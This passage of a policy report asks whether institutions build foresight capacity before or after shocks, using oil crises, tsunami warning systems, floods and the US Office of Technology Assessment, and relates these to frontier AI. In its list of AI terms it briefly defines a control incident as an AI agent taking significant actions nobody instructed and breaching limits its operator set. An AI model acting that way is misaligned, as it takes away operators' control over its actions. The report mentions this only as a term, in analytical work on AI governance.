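# Do institutions build serious foresight capacity before a technological shock, or only after?

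## The question and the terms it needs

Foresight capacity is a standing ability to look for future dangers, assess them and report the findings to people who can act. Governments, international bodies and industries have built it for some dangers but not others. Whether they built it before or after the damage can depend on which shock is counted. Governments founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 to protect their economies against another sudden loss of oil supply. This was too late for the Arab oil embargo, but 52 years before war in the Middle East blocked most oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz. In March 2026, during the Hormuz crisis, the agency's 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available from emergency reserves, which the IEA (2026) announced as its largest release ever.

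That leaves three possible answers about when institutions build serious capacity, meaning capacity with a mandate, a right to data, staff and money, a regular product and a route to decisions. They may build it only after a shock has hurt them. They may sometimes build it before a shock, because an argument or a neighbour's misfortune persuaded them. Or they may build it after one shock and so have something ready for the next, as the IEA's members did. South Korea and Taiwan did the same for disease, investing in preparations for a new epidemic after the SARS and MERS outbreaks. *Preparing for the Crises after COVID-19* (2020), from the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, credits those investments for how comparatively well both did in 2020. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2021), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries,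 reports that Finland developed one of the world's most elaborate government foresight systems after an economic crisis in the early 1990s and with its exposed geography in mind. Estonia later drew inspiration from Finland's system, so a crisis in one country can also help another build capacity.

### Foresight, early warning, preparedness and response

People often use these four words interchangeably. A river flood shows how they differ, because each refers to work done at a different time relative to the flood.

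Foresight considers what could happen years or decades ahead, without forecasting a particular flood. Prítyi and colleagues adopt the OECD's definition, the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". The British government's *Future Flooding* study of April 2004 is a good example. It used four scenarios, with different amounts of climate change and different social and economic futures, to look 30 to 100 years ahead. If policy and spending stayed the same, annual flood losses would grow in every scenario by the 2080s, with increases ranging from less than £1 billion to about £27 billion. That range is no use for deciding when to evacuate a house, but it could help change a budget. The Government Office for Science's *Flood and Coastal Defence Mid-term Review* (2011) quotes the Treasury citing the study when it raised yearly spending on flood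 and coastal erosion from £600 million to £800 million over three years. However, two people who wrote the review had served on the study's own expert group. The Treasury also gave its reasons in October 2007, a few months after severe floods, so it is hard to know how much the study would have achieved without them.

Early warning begins when a specific flood is forming. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's glossary entry *Early warning system* (2017) divides it into four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and readiness to act on it. If one element fails, the whole system can fail. One example is the flooding of the Guadalupe River in central Texas in the early hours of 4 July 2025, part of floods that killed more than 130 people across the region. The National Weather Service issued increasingly urgent warnings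 from shortly after 1 a.m. Only mayors and county judges could order an evacuation, but the state's emergency management chief testified that no system ensured they received such warnings, according to The Texas Tribune's *Plans for flood warning system floundered before Hill Country floods* (2025). Satija and Grunau's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026) reports that in Kerr County, where most of the deaths occurred, the three main officials in charge of emergencies were out of town or asleep, and dispatchers delayed alerts while waiting for a supervisor's approval.

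A warning-response gap occurs when people receive a warning but don't act on it. Nearly three weeks after the Texas flood, it was still unclear how many local officials had seen the warnings, so part of the fault may lie in delivery rather than in the response. The two problems need different remedies, because better delivery doesn't help when an official reads a warning and waits.

How early a warning must come depends on how fast the danger develops and how long the response takes. *Anticipating surprise*, a study of the Dutch public works and water agency, describes a range from the time it takes to pay off a mortgage to the blink of an eye. At Comfort, a small community downstream of Kerr County, the Guadalupe rose from hip height to three storeys in just over two hours. In Cumbria, in the north of England, authorities once had 36 hours to evacuate households before the water arrived.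 A national forecasting centre, whose history the British government tells in *Flood Forecasting Centre* (2021), gave them that time. The centre dates from 2009 and resulted from an official review of the 2007 floods, which affected about 55,000 homes. England had long-range foresight about flooding before that disaster and gained its joint forecasting centre after it.

Dating also needs care because agencies tend to credit a famous disaster with everything that followed it. In the Environment Agency's *Flood risk management 10 years on* (2017), John Curtin, then an executive director, set out improvements from the decade after the 2007 floods. A reader objected that several of them, such as telemetry, had been widespread for years, and Curtin called this "a fair point".

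Preparedness is whatever people have made ready before an emergency, such as plans, stocks, legal powers and trained staff. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) also lists evacuation arrangements and field exercises, and says preparedness must have formal legal and budgetary backing. In 2024, before the flood, the volunteer fire department in Comfort, Texas, moved a refurbished siren to the local park and connected it to a water-level sensor in a nearby creek. The siren sounds when the creek reaches a set height. This is a simple trigger, meaning a threshold that people agree on in advance and that sets off a stated action. The department then spent months teaching residents what the tones meant. The scheme cost around $50,000 to $60,000, and everyone in Comfort survived. Timing also helped. According to the Associated Press story in infonews.ca's *A small Texas community where everyone survived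 flooding has sirens* (2025), the river crested there hours after it had struck the camps upstream, when many residents were already awake. A year after the flood, Kerr County had half a dozen new sirens, but its emergency coordinator described the rules for sounding them as a "work in progress".

UNDRR's *Response* (2017) defines response as what people do directly before, during or immediately after a disaster to save lives and meet basic needs. This can overlap with preparedness. Texas, for example, had posted a boat squad in Kerr County two days before the flood. We learn little about foresight from a brave rescue, because officials can respond well to an event that they should have seen coming. An inquiry that looks only at the rescue will miss the earlier failure to anticipate the event.

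The Guadalupe also shows how the third answer, building after one shock in time for the next, can fail. The river authority raised taxes by 50% in 1988, after a deadly flood, to pay for a warning system, which later fell into disrepair. In 2016, after another deadly flood at nearby Wimberley, county commissioner Tom Moser argued for sirens. The state refused the grants, and residents objected to the price of more than $1 million and to the sirens themselves, as Moser recalls in Michigan Public's *Former commissioner of flooded Texas county says siren system would have saved lives* (2025). The authority sought state money again in 2024 but declined to proceed because the state would cover too little of the cost. The county therefore had no working system when the worst flood came.

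### Anticipatory governance

Foresight is of little use unless it informs decisions, and anticipatory governance is the wider arrangement that connects the two. The term has two common meanings. For the OECD, it means building strategic foresight systematically into the whole of government, from policy analysis to the final decision. David Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which grew out of work on nanotechnology, describes a capacity shared across society, by scientists, engineers and the public as well as officials, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston's definition suits a question about whether capacity comes before or after a shock because it includes a time limit.

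Few governments have reached either standard. Tõnurist and Orlik, in *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations*, report that systematic use of foresight is not widespread and that foresight work is poorly connected to policy. The OECD's *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government* includes German researchers' conclusion that setting up foresight units and giving them resources does not necessarily produce forward-looking policy, because foresight and policymaking can proceed in parallel without influencing each other.

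### Shocks, focusing events and near misses

In this report, a shock is a sudden event or disruption that existing institutions were not handling and that either causes large harm or plainly shows that large harm is possible. An event with few victims can therefore qualify. The United Nations has discussed a narrower category, "complex global shocks", which the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* explains as sudden catastrophes with wide-ranging effects that are beyond the capacities of states. One school of political science uses a broader definition and counts recessions and shifts in public opinion as external shocks. A definition that broad would settle the historical question in advance, because some recession or shift in opinion precedes almost every new institution.

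A focusing event is narrower than a shock. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it in 1997 as an event that is sudden and relatively rare, that harms a particular place or community or reveals the possibility of such harm, and that officials and the public learn of at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, tested COVID-19 against this definition and found that it did not fit, because the pandemic was neither geographically isolated nor, to experts, unexpected, and it unfolded over a long period. It still counts as a shock, because the disruption of early 2020 spread through whole economies within weeks.

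A near miss is an event that causes little or no harm but could easily have caused much more. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines it more strictly, as an almost complete chain of events that would have produced an accident with one more event. It calls any single event in such a chain a precursor. The town of Comfort may have had a near miss in July 2025. Its assistant fire chief, Daniel Morales, said that drought had left the creek low, and that with a full creek the town could have seen a repeat of 1978, when a flood killed 15 people there. A near miss can also be a shock if it makes the danger plain enough, but many go unnoticed outside the organisation where they happen.

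### Oil, disease and finance as evidence about AI

A technological shock, in the strict sense, comes from the spread or failure of a technology. An embargo is a political act, a pandemic is biological, and a bank run is a collapse of confidence, but this report includes them for two reasons. They leave a long record of institutions that were built, underfunded or ignored, and they resemble technological shocks in ways that matter to those institutions. They are so rare that an official may never face one, very damaging when they come, and outside the ordinary work of any single ministry. In each case, somebody also gave warning.

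That last resemblance is easy to overrate. Germany's civil protection office analysed an imaginary pandemic of a SARS-like virus in a report published in 2012, which looks prophetic now. SWP notes that the same office also examined meltwater floods, winter storms, chemical and radioactive releases, and drought. In hindsight we notice the warning that came true, but officials at the time had many warnings, and no budget could have covered them all.

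The comparison with AI needs a few terms. An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training on large amounts of data, without a programmer writing each rule. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaches a safeguard in a way that could have caused harm. A control incident is an AI incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaches limits that its operator set.

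The first reason the older cases are not a good guide to frontier AI is how fast it changes. Oil in a reserve works much as it did in 1974, so a stockpile can stay useful for decades before an emergency. Frontier models change within months, and a test that caught the dangerous abilities of one generation may miss those of the next. *Anticipating surprise* observes that with a fast-moving trend "early" can be quite late. A public body that needs a year to pass a law and install six sirens will struggle to keep up with such changes.

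Access to information also differs. Anyone with a gauge can measure a river, and doctors far from any government laboratory can notice an unusual illness. But private firms hold most of the data about frontier models, including records of what a model did during training and testing, so outsiders depend largely on what those firms disclose. Finance is the closest parallel, since banks also keep their books private, but bank supervisors have long had legal powers to inspect them.

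AI shocks also don't recur in the same form, as floods do in the same valley. The South Korean and Taiwanese governments could prepare for another coronavirus because they had already faced two. An AI incident in one year may be of little use in predicting the form of the next, which weakens the case for learning by shock. AI is an easier problem than flooding in one respect, because people decide whether to train and release a model. The older cases are therefore better evidence about institutions than about timing. They can show whether budgets survive quiet years and whether warnings reach someone with the power to act, but they cannot show how many quiet years there will be with AI.

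## What counts as serious capacity, and what counts as "before"

Whether an institution was ready before a shock depends on what we count as capacity and how we date it. Accepting one good report as proof would credit almost every government with foresight about almost everything, while accepting only a prevented disaster would rule out every country that suffered one. This section uses a standard between those extremes by turning the five parts of serious capacity into stricter tests: a legal mandate, a right to obtain data, staff and money that survive a budget round, a regular product, and a route from warning to decision. The reason for each test is clearest in a body that meets most of the others but fails that one.

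### Five tests of seriousness

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has assessed new technologies since 2002 without a legal mandate to do so. Congress put the instructions in the reports that accompany its yearly spending bills, and instructions of that kind can lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the GAO had produced 16 assessments by 2019, when it set up a dedicated office and announced plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a draft bill that would write the office into law for ten years, at $13.4 million a year. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the bill.

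British prime ministers set up a strategy staff at the centre of government in 1971 and another in 2002. Later governments closed the first in 1983 and the second in 2010. These dates come from *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which the School of International Futures, a foresight consultancy, wrote for the UK Government Office for Science. A statute helps such a body last but doesn't guarantee that it will. New Zealand created a Commission for the Future by law in 1977 and disbanded it five years later.

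A right to data matters because permission to investigate is no use without data. On 22 May 1960, the largest earthquake ever recorded sent a tsunami from Chile across the Pacific. The observatory in Honolulu had a mandate, a staff and a warning procedure, but it depended on whatever stations abroad chose to send. The first seismic readings took 63 minutes to arrive, and a telegram confirming that the wave had hit the Chilean coast took three hours. The observatory issued its warning to Hawaii nearly ten hours after the earthquake, when the wave was about five hours away.

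The international system that followed could still only ask its members for information. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *International Coordination Group for the Tsunami Warning System in the Pacific* (2004), the record of a 2003 meeting, notes that only 13 of the 25 member states had filed their national reports. The meeting also asked members for details of their sea-level stations. More than a year later, only El Salvador and some South Pacific countries had sent any, according to the Commission's *Meeting of the Officers of the International Co-ordination Group* (2004).

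A foresight body needs continued funding to count as serious capacity. The 1972 law that created the US Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, with a governing board, a director's pay grade and a list of powers, but Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 and it has no staff. To pass this test, a body has to get through at least one budget round after the attention that created it has faded. Health Canada's foresight unit, open from 2006 to 2009, did not last much longer than that. Finland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have set up large funds outside the yearly budget, which are safer, though politicians can cut those too.

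Very few committees in the US House of Representatives do any forecasting, although House rules have required nearly all standing committees to forecast developments in their fields since 1974. The committees have staff, money and the power to call witnesses, and they write the laws, so they could act on forecasts directly. But they have no regular forecasting product, and interviewees told the School of International Futures that nobody holds them to account for forecasting.

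A body can give a correct, early warning to no effect if it has no route to people who can act on it. On 26 December 2004 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii located a huge earthquake off Sumatra within minutes, and its staff tried to reach countries around the Indian Ocean. According to *26 December disaster*, a page by the UN's disaster reduction office (UNISDR), the region had no system to carry a warning to the coasts. It had no national contacts either, according to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Hands across the ocean*. The centre's procedures let it issue only its Pacific bulletin, which correctly reported no threat to the Pacific. The centre also lacked enough live sea-level data, but better data would have been little use without anyone to contact. A body passes the route test if its warning goes to someone who has the power to act and must respond, even if only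 to explain why they won't act.

The five tests measure how a body is set up, so it can pass them all and still study the wrong risks. The tests apply equally to pandemic plans that existed on paper and to the AI institutes that governments have founded since 2023.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) without a disaster to prompt it. Through the 1960s, members complained that the experts on new technology worked for the president, and in 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The law Congress passed that October required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Executive agencies had to give the office information on request. It answered to a board of six senators and six representatives,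 split evenly between the parties. The board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, which required votes from both parties.

The OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. For its last decade Congress capped its staff at 143, though the office also used contractors. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million. It had a good reputation for thoroughness, but its work was less closely tied to decisions. The reports set out options without recommending one, because many members of Congress did not want an agency telling them what to do. Committee chairs could commission reports, which gave the reports an audience, but nobody had to respond to them. A report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often came well after the decision.

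The office's most controversial work was a sceptical assessment of President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused it of putting the political goal of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, later said the office had found and reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Whoever was right, a body that may have to report unwelcome findings needs funding that its critics cannot easily withdraw, and Congress voted on the OTA's funding every year.

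Congress ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of wider cuts. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, acknowledged the office's "invaluable service" but argued that other agencies duplicated it. The Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the cost-saving effort largely symbolic. A proposal to continue the work inside the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year instead of $22 million failed. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay written while the office was under threat, notes that even after two decades of the office's work, critics' objections were strikingly similar to those raised before it existed. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left the money out.

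The OTA therefore meets the criteria for mandate, data and product, and partly meets the one for its route to decisions. It failed the funding criterion after more than twenty budget rounds.

### Finland, Singapore and Britain

Finland's general foresight system is more secure. In 1967, parliament founded Sitra, a fund that studies and invests in the country's future. Sitra has its own money and reports to parliament, not to ministers. A parliamentary Committee for the Future followed in 1993, during an economic crisis, and became permanent in 2001. In each parliamentary term, the government writes a report on the future, the ministries review their own fields, and the committee's 17 members respond. The committee's response is scheduled, but nothing in the cycle requires a minister to act on a particular danger.

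Singapore developed its foresight system inside the executive. The defence ministry used scenario planning in the 1980s and opened a Risk Detection and Scenario Planning Office in 1991, which moved to the prime minister's office four years later. In 2010 the government added a Centre for Strategic Futures and a finance ministry unit to make sure futures work informed budgets. Foresight teams work close to decision-makers, and foresight skills count towards promotion in the civil service. The system's weakness is that it owes so much to Peter Ho, who championed it through 34 years of government posts. The School of International Futures warns that reliance on a champion can leave a system fragile.

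Britain's national risk assessment is a confidential ranking of the emergencies that could strike within the next few years. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, compiles it from other departments' evidence and has published a shorter public version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. Its legal basis is incomplete, because the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 puts the duty to assess risks mainly on local bodies such as councils and emergency services. Its connection to government decisions also looks weak. In 2015, a parliamentary committee found "no comprehensive understanding across government as a whole" of the risks the country faced.

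The scores below are judgements, and people who know these bodies well could reasonably move several of them by a step.

| Body | Mandate | Right to data | Lasting staff and money | Regular product | Route to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (US) | Yes | Yes | No, closed in 1995 | Yes, but slow | Partial |
| Finland's general system | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes, every term | Partial |
| Singapore's general system | Yes, from the executive | Partial | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes |
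| UK national risk assessment | Partial | Yes, within government | Yes | Yes | Partial |

The Finnish and Singaporean scores also call for caution, because a unit that scans every subject can pass all five tests and still have nobody following the danger that arrives. It is therefore best to judge whether a unit's capacity is serious separately for each danger.

### The thin evidence on impact

The School of International Futures studied how eight governments, including those of Finland and Singapore, had built foresight into their work. Its researchers reviewed literature, interviewed people in each system and held a workshop with more than thirty experienced practitioners. They found no single way to do this, but the systems that lasted combined a supportive culture, regular processes, suitable structures and trained people. Every country except the United States had a central foresight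 unit, though officials elsewhere in government often found the units' work remote from daily pressures.

The study has much less evidence on whether foresight improves policy. Officials told the researchers that they valued foresight, but it was hard to trace particular policy changes to particular pieces of foresight work. Some units use indirect measures instead. Policy Horizons, the Canadian government's foresight centre, measures its influence partly by user feedback, demand and its own continued existence. The study scores each country's impact out of five, with top marks for Canada, Finland and Singapore, but the researchers call the scores subjective and assigned them while choosing the cases. They also counted the ability to survive a change of government as part of impact, so the scores can't be used to test whether useful systems last longer.

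Their example of the value of foresight is that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. But Singapore is also a small, rich trading state with large reserves, and the study does not separate the effect of foresight from these other factors. Bowers and Glenday acknowledge in their summary of the project, *Effective foresight by governments*, that evidence is limited on what builds and sustains the impact of foresight. The five tests therefore rest on reasoning and on cases like those above. This does not mean that foresight fails, but nobody has shown statistically that bodies which pass the tests do better.

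The interviews took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they suggest that shocks don't always build capacity. Some countries reported a steep rise in demand for foresight, but others cut back long-term planning to deal with the emergency.

Counting new foresight units would overstate how much capacity governments have built. The OECD warns that governments tend to copy structures from a few famous cases without adapting them, and that committees on the future often have limited mandates and close after a period of work, as Sweden's KOMET did.

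### Why a founding date misleads

The simplest way to date a capacity is by its founding year, but even that can be uncertain. UN News' *UN promotes efforts to set up tsunami early warning system* (2005) dates the Pacific system to 1968, while the group that runs it counts from 1965. A three-year difference rarely matters, but other problems can change whether a capacity counts as built before or after a shock.

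Like the IEA, the US tsunami warning system in Hawaii came after one shock and before another. The United States set it up in 1948, two years after a tsunami killed 159 people there and 12 years before the tsunami from Chile.

The shock that prompted a capacity may also have happened somewhere else. In 2005, governments began building tsunami warning systems for the Caribbean, the north-eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean because of the Indian Ocean tsunami a few months earlier. Someone who looked only at those three regions might conclude that the governments had acted on foresight alone.

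The hardest problem is that a prevented shock leaves no trace. Historians study disasters because disasters produce inquiries, archives and books. If early capacity prevents some disasters, the places that built it will be missing from the histories. To see how large this effect can be, suppose there are 20 domains, each with its own danger, and that institutions built serious capacity early in 8 of them.

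| | Suffered a shock | No shock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built early | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Did not build early | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

A researcher who studies only the 12 disasters will find early capacity in 2 of them, or 17%, and may report that institutions almost never build in time. The true share is 8 of the 20 domains, or 40%. In general, if *e* is the share of domains that built early, *p* is the chance of a disaster in those domains and *q* is the chance in the others, then early builders make up *ep* / (*ep* + (1 − *e*)*q*) of the disasters. That equals *e* only when *p* and *q* are the same. Here *p* is 25% and *q* is 83%, so studying only disasters leaves out 6 of the 8 early builders but only 2 of the 12 other domains.

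The table cannot show why the institutions that built capacity early suffered fewer shocks. Their capacity may have worked. They may also have been richer or luckier, or have faced milder dangers from the start. A tsunami warning can't stop a wave, but if it clears the beach, few people die and the wave gets little news coverage, so the record shrinks much as it would if the wave had never come.

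Studies of foresight can have the opposite bias. The School of International Futures chose its eight countries partly because they had active and influential systems, so it could say little about countries that tried and failed. A fair count requires listing dangers without regard to whether they led to disaster, then finding out what capacity existed for each and when.

### The tsunami comparison

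Tsunami warning is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances happen to differ roughly as a researcher would have arranged them. The science of detecting a distant tsunami was the same in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. The Pacific had suffered famous disasters in living memory and had a warning system by the 1960s, while the Indian Ocean had neither before 2004.

Pacific countries built each stage of their tsunami warning system after a tsunami. More than 90 stations around the world recorded the tsunami of April 1946, but no agency was responsible for collecting their readings in time to warn anyone. The United States then built a warning system for its own territory. In 1960 a tsunami from Chile killed 61 people in Hawaii, despite a warning, and 142 in Japan. It reached the Philippines about 23 hours after the earthquake, but the authorities there had no information on the threat,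 and 32 people were left dead or missing. Pacific countries agreed on an international system in 1965.

The Indian Ocean had no such system, although experts had raised the danger. At the 2003 meeting, the Pacific group set up a working group on a system for the Southwest Pacific and the Indian Ocean, and its chairman reported that Indonesia had decided to build a warning system. Australia was also planning an alert service, part of which still needed money and government approval. The Pacific group asked for $141,500 to cover all its planned work in every region for 2004 and 2005. Its officers met again in Honolulu from 6 to 10 December 2004 and were concerned about the lack of progress on a plan to reduce tsunami hazards in the Pacific. On 26 December, the tsunami from Sumatra killed about 230,000 people.

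The work went quickly after that, and interim warnings for the Indian Ocean began by April 2005 from the existing centres in Hawaii and Japan. Scoop's *UN Pushes Ahead With Plans For Global Tsunami Early Warning System* reported that UNESCO's director-general estimated that a permanent system would cost about $30 million, plus $1 million to $2 million a year for maintenance. Ten years after the disaster, Live Science's *Tsunami Science* described a $450 million network that was fully operational but plagued with equipment problems. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the larger one is about 3,000 times what the Pacific group had asked for in 2003.

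The comparison is imperfect because the Pacific system had support from the United States and Japan, while most countries on the Indian Ocean were much poorer. Many people also thought the risk there was low. They were partly wrong, since five fatal tsunamis had struck off Sumatra before 2004, but geologists found some of the evidence for earlier giant waves only after the 2004 tsunami. An ocean-wide system would also have done little for the nearest coast of Indonesia, where the waves approached nine minutes after the shaking stopped, though they took hours to reach many other countries.

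Kelman (2006), in *Warning for the 26 December 2004 tsunamis*, concludes that governments had acknowledged the risk but ranked other priorities higher, and that nobody could reasonably have expected an effective warning on the day. That fits the minutes of the Pacific group. Ignorance was not the main obstacle, because the method had worked in another ocean for decades and plans were under way. The disaster changed how much governments would pay and how fast they would move. This comparison does not show how much of the earlier delay was due to poverty and how much to the lack of a recent catastrophe.

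### The dating rule

Indonesia shows why the rule has to be strict. It had decided on a warning system by 2003 and had made progress by mid-2004, so a historian who dates capacity from the first decision would place it before the disaster. No warning reached the beaches. The rule therefore has four parts:

1. A capacity counts as "before" a shock only if it covered that danger, in that place, and was working when the shock struck.
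2. Its date is the day it first met the five tests in practice, whatever the date of the law or announcement. If it met only some of them, it counts as partial, and the missing ones are named.
3. Its cause is recorded separately, as the institution's own earlier shock, a shock elsewhere, or an argument without a shock.
4. If it later loses its staff, money or powers, it stops counting from that day.

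| Capacity | Measured against | Verdict | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's warning system | The 1946 wave | After | That wave |
| Hawaii's warning system | The 1960 wave, in Hawaii | Before, but partial (no right to foreign data) | Its own earlier shock |
| International Pacific system | The 1960 wave, in the Philippines | After | That wave |
| Indian Ocean system | The 2004 wave | After | Argument at first, then that wave |
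| Caribbean system | The next wave there | Before, if it still works | A shock elsewhere |
| OTA | Any technological shock since 1996 | Absent | Argument |

Whether capacity counts as built "before" a shock depends on why it was built as much as when. Hawaii's system in 1960 and the OTA in its working years both existed ahead of trouble, but Hawaii's system, like the IEA, was built in response to an earlier shock. Of the three, only the OTA is evidence that institutions can build capacity without a shock to prompt them, and it did not last.

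## Oil crises: warnings ignored in 1973, capacity used in 2026

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States, the Netherlands and several other countries. The market price of crude oil rose by almost 400%. Western governments already had committees, stock rules and a plan for sharing supplies, left over from two earlier interruptions of Middle Eastern oil, but these did little to help.

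### The rules left by Suez and 1967

When the Suez crisis of 1956 closed the canal to tankers, European governments shared out their oil through the organisation that later became the OECD. American producers pumped extra oil to fill much of the gap. The OECD kept an oil committee and a scheme for sharing oil among its European members in another emergency. In June 1967 Arab producers embargoed the United States, Britain and West Germany. They gave up within three months because other producers, including the United States, replaced the missing oil.

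The European Community then turned to stockpiles. A 1968 directive required each member state to hold enough oil for 65 days of average consumption. A second directive in December 1972 raised this to 90 days but gave governments until 1975 to comply.

Western Europe therefore had oil in storage when the embargo came, but no reliable way to agree on sharing it. The OECD scheme could start only if member governments agreed unanimously. Arab producers were treating France and Britain as friendly, and neither country wanted to lose that status by sending oil to the Dutch. Governments never started the scheme. Instead, the big oil companies spread the shortage by rerouting oil from other producers. The European stock rules did not cover the United States or Japan, and the US government had no emergency stockpile.

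The old arrangements had also relied on spare production from American wells, which no rule required anyone to maintain. By 1972 Texas regulators were letting wells pump at full rate, so little spare production was left. The arrangements had lost their most important part, so under the dating rule they stopped counting as capacity about a year before the embargo, although every committee and directive was still in place.

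### Who gave warning

The official history of the IEA, written by the agency's former chief lawyer, calls oil policy before the 1973 crisis "optimistic-passive". Governments bought cheap foreign oil, expected it to keep coming and made no joint plans for losing it. Between 1950 and 1973, net imports grew from 28% to 67% of OECD countries' oil supply, while their demand rose fivefold.

Several specialists gave public warnings. Walter Levy, an oil consultant, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1971 that the United States had largely used up its surplus capacity and that companies and governments had to take the threat of an embargo into account. His proposed remedies included larger stockpiles, more tankers and a wider range of suppliers. In April 1973, six months before the embargo, the same journal published "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here" by James Akins, who was working on energy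 at the US State Department. Akins wanted consuming countries to form an organisation to protect themselves and to avoid bidding against each other in a shortage. Jahangir Amuzegar, an Iranian ambassador, wrote in July that artificially cheap oil had discouraged the search for new supplies and encouraged waste.

Akins's article also describes attempts to act on the danger. American officials raised a common approach to energy with the Europeans around the OECD oil committee's meetings in the autumn of 1969, and again in Paris in May 1970. In late 1971 they proposed it more formally to the Europeans and the Japanese, who offered general support for the oil companies in their dealings with producers but no ideas.

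The official history is inconsistent about how well officials understood the risk. It says many energy policymakers became aware of it only in late 1973, but also that leading policymakers were fully aware of the growing vulnerability and could not act decisively. Both may be true of different people. If the second is right, the problem was a gap between warning and response, which a better forecast would not have closed. The author also had a reason to make the years before the agency existed look bad, though the journal articles and import figures support the main charge.

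According to the history, officials failed to act partly because they believed boycotts never work. That was a fair reading of the failed 1967 embargo, but that embargo failed partly because the United States had spare oil production capacity. That capacity was gone by 1973, so the earlier episode left officials overconfident.

### The exception at Shell

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell did take the possibility of a shock seriously. Its planners in London, led by Pierre Wack, had stopped relying on a single forecast and were writing scenarios, several consistent accounts of how the future might unfold. They presented a set to Shell's top managers in September 1972. Wack described the work in two 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*.

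The planners began with the interests of the producing governments. Countries such as Saudi Arabia were earning more than they could usefully spend. For them, oil left in the ground could be a better investment than money in a bank, so they had little reason to keep raising output. Demand was growing quickly, and a price agreement that companies and producers had signed in Tehran in 1971 was due to run out at the end of 1975. Wack's team concluded that prices would probably rise sharply before then. They did not predict the war or the date of the embargo.

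According to Wack, the main practical effect was in refining. Shell became more cautious about adding basic refining capacity and invested in plants that turn heavy fuel oil into more valuable products. This suited a world of expensive oil and slower growth, which much of the industry took years to accept. Wack acknowledged that many managers were slow to change their decisions.

Shell was already the second largest of the big oil companies before 1973, so later retellings are wrong to credit the scenarios with lifting it from among the weakest to among the strongest. Michael Jefferson, an economist who had worked on Shell's scenarios, disputed parts of the familiar story in 2012, and the historian Jenny Andersson has argued that the scenarios also served to promote the company's own view of the world's energy future. Shell's investments also had mixed results. In 1976 its French subsidiary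 took delivery of two of the largest tankers ever built, which it had ordered before the embargo and scrapped about ten years later.

Shell is still evidence that an institution can anticipate a shock by reasoning alone. Much of the information Wack's team used, such as the producers' incomes and the date of the Tehran agreement, was also available to governments. But while a company can prepare for scarcity by changing what it builds, it can't give a country an emergency reserve or make neighbouring countries share their oil.

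### What governments built after the embargo

On 18 November 1974, governments signed the agreement that set up the IEA. It bound them to most of what Levy and Akins had asked for.

Members had to hold enough emergency reserves to sustain consumption for at least 60 days with no net imports. They later raised this in steps to 90 days. The minimum is now 90 times a country's average daily net imports in the previous year, so a country with net imports of 365 million barrels that year must hold at least 90 million. Net exporters are exempt.

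The agreement also created a plan for sharing oil in an emergency, with a trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Companies and governments send the agency data on supplies.
2. If the group or a single member loses, or can expect to lose, at least 7% of its supply, the agency's staff make a formal finding.
3. The duty to share takes effect unless a large majority of the governing board votes to stop it.
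4. Members cut demand, draw on their stocks and redistribute what is left by a fixed formula.

The third step reversed the rule that had kept the OECD from acting in 1973, so a single government could no longer block action by withholding its consent.

The data system mattered because governments had entered the crisis with little understanding of the oil market and depended on oil companies for figures. The agency collected data from both companies and governments, and began publishing a monthly *Oil Market Report* in 1983. In the United States, Congress created the Energy Information Administration (EIA), a statistical agency whose head can publish its data and analysis without any other official's approval. Congress had already authorised the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government stock of crude oil now stored in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana.

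| Institution | Law or agreement | Months after the embargo | First working stage | Months from law to that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | November 1974 | 13 | 60-day stock duty | None |
| US Strategic Petroleum Reserve | December 1975 | 26 | First oil delivered, July 1977 | 19 |
| EIA | August 1977 | 46 | Opened, October 1977 | 2 |

The first working stage was far from full strength. The 90-day stock duty applied only from January 1980, more than six years after the embargo. The United States did not hold the first test sale from its reserve until 1985, and the reserve reached its initial target of 500 million barrels in the 1980s.

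### The first test, in 1979

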